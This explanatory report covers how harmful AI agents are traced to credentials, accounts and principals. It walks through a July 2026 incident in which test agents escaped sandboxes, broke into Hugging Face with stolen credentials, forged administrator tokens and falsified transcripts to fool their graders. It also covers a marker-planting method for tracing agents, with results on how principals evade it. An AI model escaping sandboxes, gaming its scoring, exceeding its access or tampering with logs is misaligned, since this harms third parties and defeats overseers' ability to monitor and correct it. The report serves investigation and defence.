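# Linking bank accounts, wallets and credentials to a harmful AI agent

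## What it takes to link an account to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. To act on other people's systems, it needs credentials. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a login token or an API key, which is a secret string that lets software use an online service and bills a customer for it. When an agent does harm, police, banks and technology companies can often stop it by cancelling its credentials and freezing the accounts behind them, but first they have to work out which ones it uses. This is a form of attribution, which means linking an observed act to the agent, account or person responsible, with a stated degree of confidence. It is hard because many agents have no accounts of their own and act through a person's bank login, a company's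 shared credentials or stolen tokens. A wrong link can cut a bystander off from their own money.

In a hypothetical case, Mara works in customer retention at a broadband company and sets up an agent to talk customers out of cancelling. The agent runs on a model she rents from a provider, which hosts the model and holds the customer account through which the agent calls it. The agent reads customer records and sends messages through one of her employer's service accounts (accounts made for software), which four other programs also use. Mara has also given it her own bank login so it can pay for small things like text-message credit. Over one weekend, the agent sends 300 customers increasingly nasty messages about a cancellation fee that does not exist. Twenty of them pay £200 each into Mara's bank account, and the agent moves the £4,000 to a prepaid balance at a bulk-messaging firm.

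By Monday, four parties each hold part of the story.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The customers | The messages and the payee's details | What wrote the messages, and for whom |
| Mara's bank | A valid login, twenty payments in, one payment out | The messages, and whether a person or a program used the login |
| The provider | The text going into and out of the model, the times, the customer account | What the agent then did with that text |
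| The employer | A service account reading records and sending messages | Which of five programs did it, and where the money went |

No single party has all the information needed to link an agent to an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to this split. It argues that agents are not especially anonymous, because they use the same accounts and networks as people and leave much the same traces. But a victim cannot tell which provider to ask, and the provider has detailed logs but no efficient way to find the right session among the many running at the same moment. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected. The paper grants that ordinary detective work, with platform records, financial trails and court orders,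 is enough to solve an individual case. However, it warns that every incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

### The four links

To trace a threatening message to the person behind it, an investigator has to prove which credential authorized the message, which account that credential belongs to, which agent was using the account at the time, and on whose behalf the agent was acting.

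Linking an act to a credential is usually easiest, because the service that accepted the act had to check a credential first. The bank's log links the £4,000 transfer to a session that a person or a program opened with Mara's password. The employer's log links the messages to the service account's token. So far, only the payee's details in the messages connect these two trails.

Linking a credential to an account is mostly a matter of having the issuer look it up, which means the bank for a password or the provider for an API key. The lookup gives the name of the customer who opened the account, but it isn't evidence of who has the credential today.

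Linking an account to an agent is harder. Mara uses the same bank login on her phone, so the bank records her sessions and the agent's under one name. At her employer, any of five programs could have sent the messages from the service account. An investigator can try to match times and wording. The model provider's log shows the model producing a threat at 02:14:07, and the service account sent exactly the same threat two seconds later. Such a match is good evidence when it exists, but the provider receives only the text that passes through its own systems, and whoever runs the agent can add software that rewrites the model's output before it is sent. If the agent's owner hosts the model on their own machines, there is no provider log to match against.

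Harm is harder to trace to one agent when several agents hand work to one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes three ways the search for the agent that caused an outcome can fail. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to pick out, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable alone. Suppose one of Mara's agents ranked customers by how likely they were to pay, another drafted the messages, and a third sent them. It may then be impossible to say more than that the three agents together harassed the customers.

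The last link is from the agent to its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. According to Reid and colleagues, this link can fail when the agent works through a service account that many principals share or nobody owns, when it serves several people without recording whose task it was doing, or when the organisation never tied it to an accountable person. Mara's case is ambiguous even with perfect records, because her name is on the provider account but she built the agent for her employer's benefit and on her employer's data. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, point out that a trace can also end at a definite legal person who is not the one responsible, such as a "straw principal" who stands in for somebody else.

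Each link needs its own proof. Proving that someone used Mara's password to move the money doesn't prove that it was an agent, and even if it was, the agent may not have been hers. The uncertainty also grows with each link. If each of the four links has a 90% chance of being right, given that the ones before it are right, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so an investigator who is fairly confident at every step can still be wrong about the person about one time in three.

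### Model, deployment, instance

The question "Which agent?" is imprecise. Mara rents a model, the trained system that produces the text, and thousands of other customers may use the same one, so tracing the threats to that model narrows the search very little. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network log in which an intruding agent identifies itself as a version of Claude, Anthropic's model. The name alone does not show that Anthropic sent the agent or who gave it instructions.

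A deployment is a model that someone has set up for a purpose, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. Mara's retention agent is a deployment. An instance is one running copy of it, with its own task and memory. Over the weekend her deployment might have run as a dozen instances, three of which wrote threats while the other nine sent polite reminders. Reid and colleagues want identifiers fine enough to tell such copies apart, since otherwise a log cannot show which one acted. But Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that systems increasingly create, clone and destroy short-lived agents so fast that giving each one lasting credentials becomes unworkable.

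The counts at each level can differ widely. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Which of the four (model, deployment, instance or principal) should be legally responsible for a harm is a separate question, but no one can ask it without evidence at the right level.

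### Three situations, much the same records

Now suppose that the bank and the employer have both handed over everything they hold. At least three different stories still fit.

In one, Mara wanted the money. She told the agent to invent the fee and collect it.

In another, she told it only to reduce cancellations, and it found that threats worked. Chocron and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a retention agent learns that guilt-laden messages keep customers and escalates to harassment. They call such harm unintentional because the person who deployed the agent did not seek it. They note that this does not settle how bad the harm was or whether that person bears responsibility.

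In the remaining story, Mara never set up an agent. A stranger tricked her into giving away her bank password, copied the service account's token from her work laptop, and runs an agent on a model, paying with an API key leaked from an unrelated company. The bank's records point to Mara, the employer's to a shared program, and the provider's to the company whose key leaked. All of these records are accurate, but the stranger, who is the principal, appears in none of them.

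For the bank login, the links from act to credential and from credential to account are the same in all three stories. Freezing Mara's account therefore stops the money whichever story is true, but in the last one it also locks a victim of theft out of her wages. To tell the stories apart, an investigator needs evidence about the agent and its principal: whose provider account paid for the model calls, what instructions the agent was running under, and which device opened the bank session. Each of these helps, but I would not call any of them conclusive. For instance, a principal who means harm can word the instructions innocently.

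A web page or an incoming email can contain text written to redirect any agent that reads it, and an agent that follows the text may start leaking data or moving money. Chocron and colleagues count this as unintentional harm too. The agent is Mara's and nobody else obtained her credentials, but the person who wanted the harm is an outsider who doesn't appear in any account record.

### When a search flags mostly innocent accounts

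So far the investigator has started from a known harm and worked backwards. Banks and providers also search many accounts for ones that fit a pattern. The main mistake to avoid in that kind of search is ignoring the base rate, because when real cases are rare, even a good test flags mostly innocent accounts.

Three terms make this exact. The true-positive rate is the share of real matches that a search finds. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real matches, which is what somebody about to freeze an account needs to know:

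$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true-positive rate} \times \text{share guilty}}{(\text{true-positive rate} \times \text{share guilty}) + (\text{false-positive rate} \times \text{share innocent})}$$

Suppose 10,000 customers of Mara's bank let software log in for them, and harmful agents are using 10 of those accounts. The bank's search correctly flags 90% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which comes to 9 harmful accounts and about 100 innocent ones. Harmful agents are using only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged accounts, a precision of about 8%.

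Better evidence about the links helps mainly by reducing the number of accounts the bank has to test. If the bank first narrows its search to 100 accounts that paid the same bulk-messaging firm that weekend, and all 10 harmful accounts are among them, the same test flags 9 harmful accounts and about 1 innocent one, and precision rises to about 90%. This assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they may change because the innocent accounts left in a narrower search tend to look more like the harmful ones.

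"Guilty" in the formula describes the account, not its owner. If a stranger's agent is draining Mara's account, her account is a real match, and a search with perfect precision would flag it.

### Whether agents carry identification yet

Much of this would be easier if agents had verifiable identities. In *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (November 2025) surveyed proposals for digital identities that others can check, identifiers for single instances, and explicit permissions with logs of what the agent did. They judged the frameworks to be at an early stage and thought it too soon to say whether these would work at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) added little beyond noting that some developers were working toward such protocols.

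By July 2026, Casper and colleagues had found that, of all the infrastructure being built for agents, attribution through agent-specific credentials had the strongest convergence. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests cryptographically so that the receiving site can verify where they came from. Compliance was uneven, though, and some popular agents still ignored robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that automated visitors should not access. Casper and colleagues also relay a rule from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, that an agent should act on behalf of its user and never as the user. Under that rule, Mara's agent would have had its own bank credential, naming her as the person who authorised it, and the bank could have distinguished its sessions from hers.

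China has planned a more ambitious national system. A July paper by He and colleagues, some of whom work at the state bodies involved, describes a design in which each agent signs its actions with its own key, at least when dealing with services that require it. The signature links an act directly to an agent, which replaces the first three links with one and leaves only the link from agent to principal. The Ministry of Public Security holds people's verified identities, and the State Information Center holds the connection between each agent and a pseudonym, so a legal authority has to compel both to learn a name. The system was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, and the paper contains no measurements of its performance.

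Reid and colleagues, writing in August, distinguish cases by who is in charge. Within one organisation, they say, mature standards can already tie every agent to a named owner, so the confusion over Mara's service account was avoidable. Between organisations, the logs have to be linked, which requires a shared agreement. On the open internet, no one has the authority to issue identities to everyone. Commercial platforms can issue them to their own agents, but an agent run on someone's own hardware has no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel it to carry an identity.

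## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: how the attack was linked to OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face had no agent identities to check when AI agents broke into its servers in July 2026. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to write an attack that uses it. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out through Artifactory, a package server OpenAI had set up so they could install software. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions or details of the test's scoring. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and the first evidence linking the attack to OpenAI came a week after it ended.

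### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, which the company used its own AI agents to analyze. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines instead.

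Hugging Face therefore knew in detail what the intruder had done, but very little about who it was. It could tell that the attacker was an automated system, apparently built on software for security research and working through many short-lived sandboxes. It wrote that it did not know which model powered the agents, and suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted downloadable one. Both guesses were wrong, and either would have led an investigator to look for a hostile outsider. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and on a research model that it never meant to release, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

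The log contained so little information about the source because much of the attack came through other people's computers. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which describes a sandbox at an outside provider as the agents' base for the entire campaign. The provider was Modal, a cloud computing company, and the sandbox belonged to one of its customers. Tracing the traffic would have led to Modal, and Modal's records would have led to that customer, whom the agents had also hacked. Other requests went through a public screenshot service, which loads a web page and returns a picture of it, so Hugging Face's server would have recorded a visit from that service.

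### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's disclosure. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The disclosure contained no server names, account names or other identifiers that OpenAI could have compared with its logs.

OpenAI had earlier signs that its agents were misbehaving. According to its August technical report, responders traced an alert on 27 June to ExploitGym agents that were probing the network and using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.

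Another alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs that evening, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. The activity came from agents in later runs that were breaking into OpenAI's own network, and it had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. However, this second intrusion led OpenAI to the evidence of the first.

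Responders found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1 and has not named. They traced the file to a single account, which belonged to a user whose credential had leaked. The agents had found the credential in a public archive of pasted text on 9 July and used the account to store files until 13 July. OpenAI preserved the account's files as part of removing the agents' material from public view.

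On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, so the old ones no longer worked. It also said that its own investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company had not realised until that exchange that its test was connected to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*.

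The three matches prove different things. The two rotated credentials show that OpenAI's agents held secrets that Hugging Face's intruder had also taken. They do not prove that the agents were the intruder, because different attackers can copy the same secret. The match is stronger evidence if the credentials were stored on Hugging Face's production servers, where few people could have read them, than if they were user tokens that anyone could have copied from a public page. OpenAI rightly claims only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident.

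Unlike a shared secret, the hostname points to an organisation, because it shows that Hugging Face's evidence referred to a server that OpenAI ran. However, an outsider who had broken into that server could have left the same trace. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so some contact between the two companies' systems would have looked ordinary.

Both companies had found the same hiding place, the Organization 1 account. This is weak evidence on its own, because the account's credential was public and a stranger could have been using it too. It is also not independent of the credential match, because OpenAI found the credentials in that account. An unrelated thief storing stolen credentials there would have produced both matches. The hostname makes that explanation much less plausible.

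Together, the matches tied the attack to OpenAI's test environment, but they could not show what had acted from inside it. Investigators needed the agents' transcripts to establish that, because these record what each agent reasoned and did. On 20 July OpenAI judged the two incidents "likely related", and the next day it announced that its models had carried out the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

This was good detective work, but it also took a lot of luck. The agents happened to trigger an alert while doing something else, and they had left Hugging Face's credentials where OpenAI would search. Responders could reasonably have deleted the contents of the storage account to contain the damage, but that would have destroyed the evidence that led them to call Hugging Face. Chocron and colleagues propose a more direct method, in which the victim plants markers that a provider can search for in its logs.

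### Whose credentials they were

OpenAI's technical report describes dozens of credentials and accounts. These five groups matter most for attribution:

| Credential or account | Whose it was | How the agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Hugging Face user credentials | Users of the platform | One agent found them in a public dataset | Shared them so that other agents could write to the platform |
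| One shared Artifactory credential | OpenAI | OpenAI gave it to many workloads | Left messages for each other and gained administrator rights |
| 22 administrator accounts | The agents created them on OpenAI's server | They used administrator rights they had stolen or forged | Controlled the package server |
| A storage account at Organization 1 | A user of that platform | The credential had leaked onto the public internet | Stored stolen credentials and attack files |
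| A container (an isolated space for running software) at Modal | A Modal customer | The customer's application required no login, and the agents exploited it | Relayed traffic and launched attacks |

A line in Hugging Face's log might show a file written to a dataset with a user's token on 11 July. Hugging Face can identify the token's owner within seconds, but that user had only been careless with it. An agent had found the token the day before, checked that it allowed writing, and posted it to the agents' message board. Any agent that read the board could have used it to write the file. Sending the request through the Modal container would have hidden even the network it came from.

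OpenAI could not have used credentials to tell the agents apart on its own server either. It had deliberately given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, so one agent's log entries looked like another's. After the crash in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, but by 9 July agents were getting anonymous tokens from the rebuilt server, which are even less useful for identifying them.

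Even separately named administrator accounts could not reliably be linked to a single agent, because the agent that obtained an administrator's rights was not always the one that used them. On 26 June one agent tricked Artifactory into issuing an administrator token, and another agent used the token to create an account. On 19 July agents running on yet another unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the server's cache. They used it to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted as genuine. A perfect log would have recorded a valid administrator's actions without identifying the agent behind them.

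People outside the two companies had less evidence. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI huggingface attack* analyzes scripts and data that the agents left on public pages. Based on differences between the scripts, it tentatively distinguishes two connected families of attacker, or possibly two phases of a single family. The attack actually involved about 700 agents.

### Who a blanket block would have hit

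If Hugging Face and the outside services had blocked every account that appeared in the evidence, the 14 users would have lost access to their own models and datasets. The owner of the storage account would also have lost access, and the Modal customer would have lost a running application. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models had only read from two of these accounts and had not used them to further the attack. A rule that blocks every account an agent has entered would have blocked those two as well.

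Hugging Face would also have had to block parts of its own systems. The agents took credentials for its cloud systems, messaging platform and source code. They used one stolen key to add the Modal customer's container to Hugging Face's corporate VPN, the private network for its staff, so a list of devices on that network would have included an outsider's machine. According to *Further public evidence of the OpenAI huggingface attack*, they probably also used a staff member's token to write to a dataset under an official Hugging Face account.

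The same analysis lists five other Hugging Face accounts as the attackers' own. That may be right, but OpenAI told outside investigators that it had not seen any agent succeed in creating an account on the platform. If OpenAI missed nothing, those five accounts also belonged to other people.

Hugging Face responded by revoking and rotating the affected credentials. This stops every agent that holds a copy, while the owner keeps the account and only needs a new token. It worked quickly, and on 13 July agents were telling each other on the message board that their Hugging Face tokens had become invalid.

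Hugging Face ended the intrusion a week before anyone knew whose agents had carried it out. Without knowing who was running the agents, it could not stop them at the source. OpenAI kept running the test, and on 19 July its agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own network.

### Telling 1,200 agents apart

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on site over three visits and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They found that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack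 ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The board had no login system that the researchers could use to identify the agents. Agents posted by creating folders on Artifactory and using their messages as the folder names, and they signed with handles they made up, often from their task numbers. Several agents could have the same task, so the handles included 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. At first the researchers did not know whether a handle always belonged to the same agent.

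To check whether each handle referred to one agent, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one. This convinced the researchers that a handle usually refers to one agent, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

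The researchers used the transcripts and the board together to identify the agents behind the decisive steps. The agent that called itself 38148c found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and the next morning it worked out how to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. That afternoon, JAN183411 became the first to run its own commands on them. But many agents were also doing work assigned by other agents. Of 30 agents the researchers sampled, nine had at some point received assignments from a single coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

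The agents had trouble telling each other apart too. On 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Each posted a public key next to its handle, which other agents could use to check that later messages came from whoever had posted the key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. The scheme could not prove that an agent was honest when it first claimed a handle, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

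How OpenAI chose the transcripts greatly affected how much of the activity they covered. For the second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked mostly by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. When the researchers took 15 messages about the attack and looked for their authors, they found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board's location. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the resulting 1,300 or so transcripts cover a bit over 90% of activity on the board.

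The broader search would produce false accusations if anyone used it to assign blame, because about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join the attack. If an investigator had treated every agent on the board as an attacker, the precision would have been about 58%, even with perfect records of who was there.

The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to check a clock. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Matching by time would therefore mostly have worked, but an error as large as the worst one could easily lead to an act being attributed to the wrong agent.

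### Transcripts that the agents had altered

A provider's transcripts are usually the best evidence for linking an account to an agent, but some of these agents had learned to falsify theirs. A transcript records each command an agent gives and the output it gets back. Agents first found ways to insert false text into the output. Later they broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out commands, so that the transcript recorded one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

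Wijk and colleagues found clear cases of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they examined. All were small, obvious experiments. In the reasoning that the researchers saw, the agents wanted to fool the program they believed would score their work, not human investigators. The agents also tried to edit earlier parts of their transcripts, but the researchers found no case in which they succeeded. None of this seems to have misled anyone about who attacked Hugging Face. But the same technique could hide a theft or make an innocent agent look guilty, much as human hackers plant false evidence.

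The true share may be higher than 7%. The researchers' search missed at least one agent that they knew from other evidence had altered its transcript, and they could not rule out subtler changes designed to escape notice. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may be describing different logs; if not, they contradict each other. A smaller discrepancy is the number of credentials found. Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones, while OpenAI puts the total at 14.

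The researchers report other limits on their investigation. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later takeover of OpenAI's own network. The researchers could not query the unreleased model or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they write that they disclose any removal important to their conclusions. Their copy of the message board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it. They think it unlikely that agents had changed the board, but could not rule it out.

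Perhaps the most awkward limitation is the researchers' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. A single transcript could run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so three people could not have read all the transcripts. The AI analysts made mistakes that took the researchers some time to catch. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

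On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

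## Planting markers to trace an agent to its provider account

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through evidence that the agents happened to leave behind. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a connection on purpose. Someone with authority to investigate, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants distinctive content where the agent will read it. When the agent passes the content to its model, the provider's logs record it, and the provider can look up which customer account made the call.

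Suppose Mara's agent is still threatening customers on Sunday evening, and one of them lets the police reply from her phone. They write that she will pay if the company confirms her reference, KV-83TQ4N, which they have just made up. The agent reads the message at 19:42 and sends it to its model. The police don't know which model the agent uses, so they give the reference and the time to every provider that takes part in the scheme. Each provider searches only the sessions (connected series of model calls) that were active around 19:42, and one finds the reference in a session on Mara's account. That provider can then warn Mara, suspend her account or, if the police have the right legal order, tell them who she is.

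The search identifies the provider account but not where the £4,000 went. If the account's API key has leaked, the search also doesn't identify who is running the agent.

### Exact text

The invented reference is an exact-text marker, a string the provider finds by searching for those exact characters. A long random string is very unlikely to appear in another session by chance. Chocron and colleagues tested such markers in conversations. Their search found nearly all of them, with almost no false matches, as long as the agent passed messages to its model unchanged, but it found only about 20% when they simulated a principal trying to evade the search.

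Any passage the agent has read can serve as a marker if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions in the window, so investigators don't always have to plant one. For example, a customer's angry reply from Saturday could identify the session even after the agent has stopped.

US investigators have already used text in a similar way to find a person. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) describes an undercover agent who chatted with the unknown administrator of several websites for child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers he got. A warrant ordered OpenAI to hand over information about the person who had entered those prompts, and OpenAI apparently complied. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely because the account had to contain one specific prompt and two long, specific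 answers.

An exact match shows only that a session contained the text. If the customer pastes the exchange into her own chatbot to ask whether the threat is real, her session will contain the reference too. Someone has to check the time of the match and the rest of the session, which should usually show whether the session was the agent's or the customer's.

### Markers of meaning and the m-of-k rule

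A marker of meaning is a feature of the content, such as the writer's mood, a topic or the kind of organisation a web page belongs to. The police might write as an anxious, very polite customer who keeps mentioning local politics. The provider then needs a classifier, a small model trained to recognise each feature. These markers often survive rewording, and the agent may need the information in them. For example, a scam agent that ignores its target's mood will be less convincing.

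The trouble is that plenty of innocent sessions also involve anxious, polite customers. Chocron and colleagues therefore combine several markers. The investigator draws k markers at random from a longer list and keeps the draw secret from the agent's principal. The provider flags a session if the classifier finds at least m of the k. If each marker appears in an innocent session with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a false match is

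$$P(\text{false match}) = \sum_{i=m}^{k} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

If p is 10%, a search for one marker flags 10% of innocent sessions, while a search that requires at least three of five markers flags only 0.9%. If the classifier recognises each planted marker 90% of the time, the second search still flags 99% of marked sessions.

Real features do not occur independently, though. A hospital charity's website will probably look like both a medical page and a charity page. In one setting of the paper's hacking test, the classifier reported an average of two out of 28 possible markers in each unmarked session, or about 7%. If markers occurred independently at that rate, five of a given seven would match in about 0.003% of sessions. The measured rate was 1.4%, roughly 400 times higher. The paper acknowledges that how often each marker occurs does not determine how often they occur together.

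The markers also have to be fairly common, because rare features would stand out to a principal looking for them. But the more common a feature is, the more likely it is to appear in an innocent session and cause a false match. The researchers therefore checked each candidate against 500 ordinary samples and discarded the very rare and very common ones.

### Results in three settings

For the conversation test, a language model wrote 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations. The web test used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, which another model rewrote to include the markers. For the hacking test, the researchers built 15 small websites with security flaws and set an agent to break into them. The agent read marked pages as it worked. These were the results with five markers:

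| Setting | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Innocent matches in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |

The true-positive rates are impressive, but the false-positive rates are far too high to justify accusing anyone. They also depend heavily on the investigator's choice of markers. An earlier version of the paper marked web pages by layout instead of subject and reported almost no false matches among about 7,000 unmarked pages when a match required at least two of five markers.

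The hacking results come from a small sample. The five-marker test had only 28 marked sessions, so 96.4% means 27 of them, and the researchers measured false positives on 150 unmarked sessions. In both the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier may have been responding partly to length.

Stricter settings reduce false matches but miss more real ones. In the hacking test, with five out of seven markers required, the main setting found every marked session and wrongly flagged 3.8% of unmarked ones. When the researchers made the classifier more cautious about each marker, it found 84.4% of marked sessions and wrongly flagged 0.7% of unmarked ones. At an even more cautious setting, these rates fell to 71.9% and 0.1%. The researchers chose the main setting after seeing how all of them performed, which tends to make a result look better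 than it would on new data. The test also had only 150 unmarked sessions, too few to establish a rate as low as 0.1%.

The researchers also simulated principals who tried to evade the search. In the main hacking setting, the true-positive rate fell from 100% to 96.9% when the principal knew only that there might be markers, and to 84.4% when they also knew the list of possible markers. In conversations with nine markers, a principal who knew the list reduced the rate to 92% when the provider required two matches and to 47% when it required four.

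Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion damages the agent's own work. They have good evidence for this with exact-text markers, where agents succeeded in 23 of 45 hacking attempts without evasion and 4 of 45 with it. The evidence is weaker for markers of meaning. Without evasion, agents' success rate ranged from 21% to 50% on marked sites, compared with 46% on unmarked sites. With five markers, agents whose principals knew the list of markers did slightly better than agents that made no attempt at evasion (7 successes against 6, out of 28 each). Evasion lowered success in the tests with three, six and seven markers, but these samples are too small to show by how much.

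The protocol has had little published follow-up. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, an anonymous study, tests the m-of-k rule on 200 artificial chats, using keyword lists instead of a trained classifier. After software reworded the chats, a search that required two out of two markers found 47.5% of them. Adding a third marker while still requiring two raised this to 78.5%, whereas requiring all three lowered it to 32%. Investigators can therefore find more reworded chats by planting more markers than the search requires.

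None of these searches wrongly flagged any of the study's 200 unmarked chats, but that is weak evidence that a large search would avoid false matches. A search with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would have about a 37% chance of flagging none of 200 unmarked chats, yet it would wrongly flag about 500 of 100,000 unmarked sessions.

### Searching 100,000 sessions

Take one of the stricter settings that Chocron and colleagues report, with a true-positive rate of 79.0% and a false-positive rate of 0.20%. Suppose that 100,000 sessions are active at a provider during the window and at most one of them belongs to the harmful agent. The provider should expect about

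$$100{,}000 \times 0.002 = 200$$

innocent matches. If the agent does use this provider, its session will be among the matches 79% of the time. The precision is then about 0.4%, so suspending every account on the list would hit roughly 200 innocent customers to stop one agent.

The police could then send the agent another message with fresh markers, and the provider could test the same sessions again. If errors in the two tests are independent, the expected number of innocent sessions that pass both is 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.4. The guilty session passes both with probability 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%. Precision rises to about 61%, a large improvement but still too low to justify suspending an account without further checks.

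That figure assumes the police have asked the right provider. At a provider that doesn't host the agent, every matching customer is innocent, and with 0.4 matches expected, there is about a 33% chance of at least one. If the police also ask four other providers of the same size, the chance that at least one of them reports an innocent customer is about 80%.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. An innocent session usually matches for a reason that lasts, such as a customer who is still angry ten minutes later, and a very long session has more chances to match in each test. If one in ten of the 200 innocent sessions that matched in the first test also matched in the second, 20 would remain instead of 0.4. The guilty session's results may be linked too, because an agent that passed on the first set of markers will probably pass on the next. The chance of finding it twice could therefore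 be higher than 62%.

A better second test would use different evidence. Provider staff could read the 200 sessions and check which ones involve a broadband cancellation fee, and whether the model wrote the message the customer received. This would quickly rule out most innocent people, but staff would have to read the private conversations of about 200 people whom nobody had any other reason to suspect.

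Chocron and colleagues want the provider to rank the matches by strength and give reviewers a short list, rather than punish anyone automatically. Only authorised investigators could request a search, and the provider would verify their identity, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. If the police also know to within a few seconds when the agent read their message, the provider can ignore every session that made no model call in those seconds, which may leave far fewer than 100,000 sessions to search.

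### Reaching the agent and getting a provider to search

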